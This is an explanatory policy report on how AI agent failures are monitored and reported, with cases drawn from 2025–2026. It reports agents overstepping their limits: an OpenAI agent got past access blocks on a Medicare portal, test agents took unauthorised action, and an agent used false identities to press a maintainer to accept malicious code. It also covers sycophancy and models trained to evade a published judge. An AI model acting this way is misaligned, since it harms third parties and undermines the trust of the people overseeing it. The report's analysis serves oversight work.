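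Press reports cover strange or embarrassing failures that someone outside the company noticed, and they rarely contain what an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing processes rely largely on public data and so leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought and browser history. It recommends that developers and operators keep such records and give them to investigators on request. For the parcel company's false refund, a news story might quote the customer, but only the trace would show that the refund tool had timed out.

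Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes an industry reporting scheme proposed by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Companies that joined would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records. Such a scheme could collect better evidence than a news monitor, but the companies with the most to hide could choose not to join.

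### How long disclosure takes in practice

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that, as of 30 October, the ledger held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

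Operators need the exact version because one name can cover several models, as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does. They also need the root cause to know whether the fault was in the model or in a prompt that nobody else uses.

These figures come from Manifold, a security vendor that benefits if companies worry about agents. Manifold also judged whether a root cause was "fully" disclosed. But the selection of cases probably makes the record look better than it is, because incidents that companies have kept secret can't appear in the ledger, and any that come to light later will have longer delays than most of those already there.

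Manifold's 70-day median and California's 15-day deadline measure different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that companies are nearly two months late. Manifold counts from the agent's first action to disclosure, while SB 53 counts from the developer's discovery to a confidential report. A company that took 60 days to notice an intrusion and published an account ten days later would match Manifold's median and still meet a 15-day deadline.

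Some delay before publication is reasonable, since details of a security flaw can help attackers until it is fixed. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, called 70 days "long" but told IT Brew that the right interval depends on the incident and how long repairs take. These reasons for delaying publication don't justify a delay in telling the affected organisation, which may be the only one able to fix the flaw.

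Other counts differ because they measure different things. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb, about half as many as Manifold found in a much shorter period. Both numbers are lower than the figure OpenAI gave an Australian inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents involving its misaligned agents.

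### The Medicare portal case

One of those organisations was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. Documents released by the Australian government show how long each stage took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers events up to mid-September, and other reports cover the rest. The dates in this table are Australian.

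| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
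| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the main cybersecurity bodies learn of the incident |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The delay drew more criticism than the incident itself. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its use of a public mailbox unacceptable.

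Eighty-three days passed between the access and the email. For up to the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, but it knew for at least the last 29. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August at the latest, but would not have made OpenAI discover the access any sooner. The government then took about nine days to pass the news from a shared inbox to the Prime Minister's office. A law that named a recipient with staff on duty could have prevented most of that delay.

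OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a fair reason to delay a public statement, since an early account can be wrong, but a poor reason not to warn the portal's owner, which could have checked its own systems in the meantime. At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The EU follows the same principle by allowing an incomplete first report.

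SB 53 would not have required a report, even if its 15-day reporting deadline had applied to the case. The agent injured nobody, and the data involved consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names. A report under that law would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law would not have required anyone to notify Services Australia.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. He said the company would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering as it prepares AI safety legislation for 2027.

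### Whether near misses should count

The Medicare case did little harm but exposed a serious failure of control. GovAI recommends that laws cover such near misses, including those that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the worst cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a pilot of "safe harbour" arrangements that would protect companies that report early.

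A harm threshold misses dangerous conduct that happens to cause no harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes trials in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real projects or people outside the exercise. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so there was no harm to report. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have damaged every product that used the project.

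US agencies have moved some way towards this view. On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, without instruction from an operator or attacker. This definition is based on what the agent did, whereas most of California's is based on who got hurt. It would fit the Medicare case well, but not a false refund promise, which breaks no limit on the agent's task.

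The main objection is volume. In a simulation of coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At a million tasks a day, a duty to report every flag would produce about 630 reports a day, some of them false alarms, and the office receiving them would struggle to find the dangerous ones. A workable rule would need a narrower trigger, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, which would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases.

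A safe harbour could bring in reports that companies would otherwise withhold, but one that was too broad would also protect a developer that ignored repeated warnings. Limiting it to prompt and complete reports would reduce that risk.

Wider triggers would still leave out companies that the laws don't bind. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that a computer worm could run on publicly available AI models and adapt its strategy as it spread. When someone runs such a model on their own machines, no developer checks the logs, and the model may be too small for SB 53 to cover. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires the office to review reports from frontier developers but only permits it to review those from the public.

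## Where monitoring and incident reporting part

Lower legal thresholds would bring authorities more incident reports, but a failure rate can't be calculated from reports on single events alone. A report on a fatal hallucination, for example, doesn't include how many harmless answers the same agent gave that week. Even a known failure rate wouldn't show what happened to the people who received the bad answers.

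| | Monitoring | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A rate, such as false answers per 100 conversations | One event |
| Trigger | None, because it runs continuously or on a schedule | Usually harm above a legal threshold |
| Denominator | The conversations, turns or tasks checked | None |
| Speed | Minutes for a severe action that a monitor catches, months for a change in a rare failure | Usually days after discovery, but discovery can take months |
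| Reader | Mostly the company's own staff | An authority, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Standard of proof | A difference larger than chance would produce | In the EU, at least a reasonable likelihood that the system led to the harm |
| What it misses | Failures that nobody defined or sampled, and what they did to people | Small harms spread over many people, and harms that nobody traces to the system |

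Monitoring and incident reporting overlap in practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) treats monitoring after release as the way a company detects incidents and keeps the records that explain them. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors can detect a crashed server more easily than a false answer, so the share reported by people could well be higher for agents.

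Monitoring is much better than incident reporting at finding small increases. If 10 million people each have ten conversations a month with an assistant, and the share containing a false medical claim rises from 0.05% to 0.07%, there will be 20,000 more such conversations a month. But the average user would see one about every 12 years instead of every 17, so no user could notice the change, and each complaint would look like an isolated mistake.

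An incident report explains a rare event better than monitoring does. In the visa case Hoefer describes, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. Averaged over all of Anthropic's test runs, the 20 visa applications would come to almost zero per run. The account gives engineers a cause they can fix and shows that the State Department should be warned.

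### Three cases

| Case | Would monitoring detect it? | Would it plausibly meet a present legal trigger? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers from a support agent rise from 5% to 7% | Yes, in about five days at the parcel company's volume, if someone checks the answers | No | How much harm one false answer does |
| OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Yes, if OpenAI had been measuring flattery | Not on the published facts, but possibly in the EU | Whether anyone can trace a serious injury to the update |
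| An OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare portal | Only if a monitor checks every run, including internal tests | Probably not | The agent hurt nobody and saw no patient records |

At 15,000 conversations a month, the first case means 300 more false answers for the parcel company. If each leaves a customer £40 short, customers lose £12,000 in total. A vendor with 200 clients of that size would be responsible for 60,000 more false answers and £2.4 million in losses. A single error that cost one customer £2.4 million would look like serious harm to property, but 60,000 errors of £40 each do not. According to Sidhu and colleagues, regulators haven't settled how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. The EU's duty wouldn't cover a customer-service agent anyway, even if the rate were 70%, because it isn't a high-risk system.

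OpenAI had more than enough traffic to detect a change from the GPT-4o update, but its release tests didn't measure flattery. A monitor that checks for a fixed list of failures can miss a large change in anything else.

None of the reporting duties applied in April 2025. Under the present EU rules, OpenAI would have to report the update if the flattery had led, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The case of a user who stopped taking essential medicine with the model's encouragement could qualify, but OpenAI would first have to learn of it and connect it to those few days. The incident's end date would also be hard to fill in because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template does not define it. OpenAI could give the Sunday when it changed the prompt, the Tuesday when it finished restoring the old model, or the day the last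 user stopped acting on the advice.

The Medicare access is too rare to show up reliably in a sampled rate. Information Age reports that OpenAI found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even 1,000 intrusions in a billion runs would be one in a million, and a random sample of 100,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of including one. A monitor that checks each run has a better chance, because the Medicare run contained warning signs. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. According to the AI Incident Database, it also got past repeated access blocks on the Medicare site and wrote files to an internal server.

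The victim's monitoring failed too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to creating a legal duty to report, but access to aggregate statistics and file names is probably not serious enough to qualify. The breach might have qualified if the agent had used the same flaw to reach patient records.

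### How drug safety joins the two

Medicines regulators faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. A clinical trial may include a few thousand people, which is too few to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators therefore combine three kinds of evidence after a drug goes on sale.

Drug safety monitoring starts with individual reports. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected adverse reactions without having to prove that the drug caused them. In the EU, manufacturers must pass on reports of serious reactions within 15 days. Each report describes a patient, the drug, the dose and the reaction, much as an AI incident report describes one event.

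The manufacturer also files periodic safety reports, which relate the cases to how many people took the drug and for how long. Twelve cases of liver injury in 400,000 patient-years is a rate of 3 per 100,000. Nine cases in 100,000 patient-years is a rate three times as high, although the count is lower. By default, EU manufacturers file these reports every six months for a drug's first two years on the market and less often after that.

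Between periodic reports, regulators search the single reports for signals, meaning reactions that appear with one drug more often than expected. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports that link the drug to a certain reaction, and $b$ is the number of other reports about the drug. For all other drugs, $c$ and $d$ are the same two counts. If 30 of a drug's 600 reports mention liver injury, compared with 2,000 of 200,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. A ratio of 5 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the drug is five times as dangerous.

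The formula needs no count of patients, which makes it attractive for AI. A vendor could compare complaints about two versions of an agent even if it didn't know how many conversations each had handled. Suppose 24 of 200 complaints about the new version concern false refund promises, compared with 50 of 1,000 about the old one. The ratio is 2.4. But if the vendor then fixed an unrelated fault and the new version's other complaints fell from 176 to 76, the refund share would double to 24% even though the number of refund complaints hadn't changed. The ratio can therefore prompt an investigation, but it can't replace a rate of complaints per conversation.

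An authority could do the same with incident reports from many companies if each report gives the model's exact version. Few public disclosures include the version, according to IT Brew.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also takes medicine and transport as models. It recommends collecting reports of adverse events from companies and the public, and notes that some existing systems encourage reports by keeping them anonymous or confidential. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows from disease surveillance. It sorts each type of harm into a phase, such as rare emergence, rapid expansion or an uncontrolled endemic state, and suggests that regulators tighten supervision when a harm moves into a worse phase.

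The scheme can run on public data now, but according to the paper it needs better figures on exposure. Without them, growth in use or a surge in press interest could look like a rapid increase in the harm.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Unlike a drug, which keeps the same formula for years, an AI product may change every week. If the share of flattering replies rose from 2% to 10% for five days and then returned to 2%, the six-month average would rise only to about 2.2%. A useful periodic report on an AI product would therefore have to give a rate for each version and the dates it was live.

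Exposure is also harder to define, because agent use has no standard unit like the patient-year, and harm is harder to attribute. When a patient develops a rash, the doctor can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. If a user leaves a job after a chatbot praised the idea, nobody can rerun the decision without the chatbot. Researchers can estimate how many people would have had a rash without the drug, but they have no such baseline for bad decisions.

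AI developers have a large advantage over drug manufacturers, though. Manufacturers learn only about the patients someone reports, while developers can record nearly every use, count exposure exactly and replay a failed conversation on another version. They can often establish that the agent gave a false answer, and sometimes why, even when nobody can show what the answer led to. This is a reason to base periodic reports on failures and reserve incident reports for harms and serious breaches of control.

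### Proposals for periodic reporting

Official proposals in 2026 were mostly about incidents. In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare case. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they include considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government also announced six duties for frontier AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. None of the six requires publishing failure rates. The reporting deadline is undecided, but TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests it could match the 72 hours that Australian law gives firms to disclose an intrusion.

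In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It identifies ten gaps in the law, which the Society for Computers & Law lists in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They include the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, but not the lack of regular reporting of failure rates.

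Ten members of the US House of Representatives wrote to House leaders in September that the country can't rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. A law that covered only incidents a company had already found would have the same weakness.

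The most developed proposal for publishing rates comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They suggest that developers put forecasts of misbehaviour in system cards and later publish how accurate those forecasts were. Each check would cover whether the developer missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether it correctly predicted the direction of each change, and how close its predicted rates were to the actual ones. The public would get real production rates, but only around each release, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement on a schedule to catch drift between releases.

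A notice of regression would be something between a periodic rate and an incident report, because a change in a rate would trigger it. The phase labels in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* are similar, but they track incidents across the industry, not one product's failures. Suppose a rule required notice whenever a listed failure became at least a quarter more common and remained so for two weeks. The support agent's rise from 5% to 7% would qualify. The GPT-4o update would not, because OpenAI withdrew it within days, and neither would the Medicare access, which was a single event. Such notices would therefore cover failures that incident laws miss, but would not replace those laws.

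The third kind of proposal would let auditors see the records. An auditor with access to a model can test what it might do, but needs logs to see what it did to real users. The duties announced in Australia cover only access to models. Sidhu and colleagues recommend records complete enough for an independent reviewer to trace the steps that led to an incident. They also want incident reports to be machine-readable, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown, so that an authority could combine many reports without treating guesses as facts.

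A survey of 11 developers' public safety frameworks found that about half mentioned a dedicated process for responding to incidents, and only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's clearly covered tracing harmful output back to the model that produced it. These gaps suggest how far practice would have to change, though companies may do more in private than their frameworks describe.

### Objections and replies

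A company that has to publish a failure rate has a reason to make the number look good. It could choose a lenient judge, define failure narrowly, or sample the easy conversations. More subtly, it could train the model against the published judge, so that the model learns to avoid being flagged without failing less often. Auditors could counter this by drawing the sample themselves and grading it with a second judge that the company has never seen. That works for common failures, but for rare ones the auditors would probably have to test the company's judge with staged failures instead.

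Published rates could also mislead buyers even if every number were accurate. Suppose two vendors' agents answer tracking questions and refund claims.

| | False answers, tracking | False answers, refunds | Share of refund claims | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Vendor B | 0.8% | 8% | 50% | 4.4% |

Vendor B's agent is better at both tasks, yet its overall rate is more than twice as high because it handles more refund claims. Epidemiologists solve the same problem by applying each group's rates to one standard population. If half of each vendor's conversations were refund claims, A's rate would be 5.5% and B's would stay at 4.4%. Vendors could publish a rate for each type of task and let buyers weight the rates by their own mix of tasks. The rates would still be hard to compare if the vendors used different judges, so a regulator might do better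 to start by comparing each vendor only with its own past results.

Privacy mainly hinders access to logs. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator needs detailed logs, while privacy rules favour keeping as little data as possible. Auditors could work on the company's own systems and take away only totals, but someone would still have to read some conversations.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI might never have found the intrusion if it had deleted its stored runs after 30 days. Those runs were internal tests, so keeping them put few customers' privacy at risk. A rule could therefore require developers to keep test logs longer than users' conversations.

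Companies object most strongly that reporting penalises vendors that monitor more closely. A vendor that checks 10,000 conversations will find more failures than one that checks 100, and its records could become evidence against it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's review suggested a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. But the review also recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict authorities' use of a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement action against it. Piper Alderman notes that the government accepted that recommendation but left the protections out of its announcement of the new duties.

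Such protections are a good reply if they cover the disclosure but not the underlying conduct. A company that reported promptly could still be penalized for ignoring a fault it already knew about. Good monitoring records could also help a company show that it took reasonable steps.

A duty that binds every developer would also remove the disadvantage of publishing first. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies currently choose whether to disclose a breach like the Medicare one, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. But they supported reporting breaches, which are rare and which they already disclose in part. Neither has offered to publish failure rates regularly. If the law requires companies to report only the failures they know about, a company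 can comply by not looking for them, so a duty to publish rates would have to include a duty to measure them, with a minimum sample.
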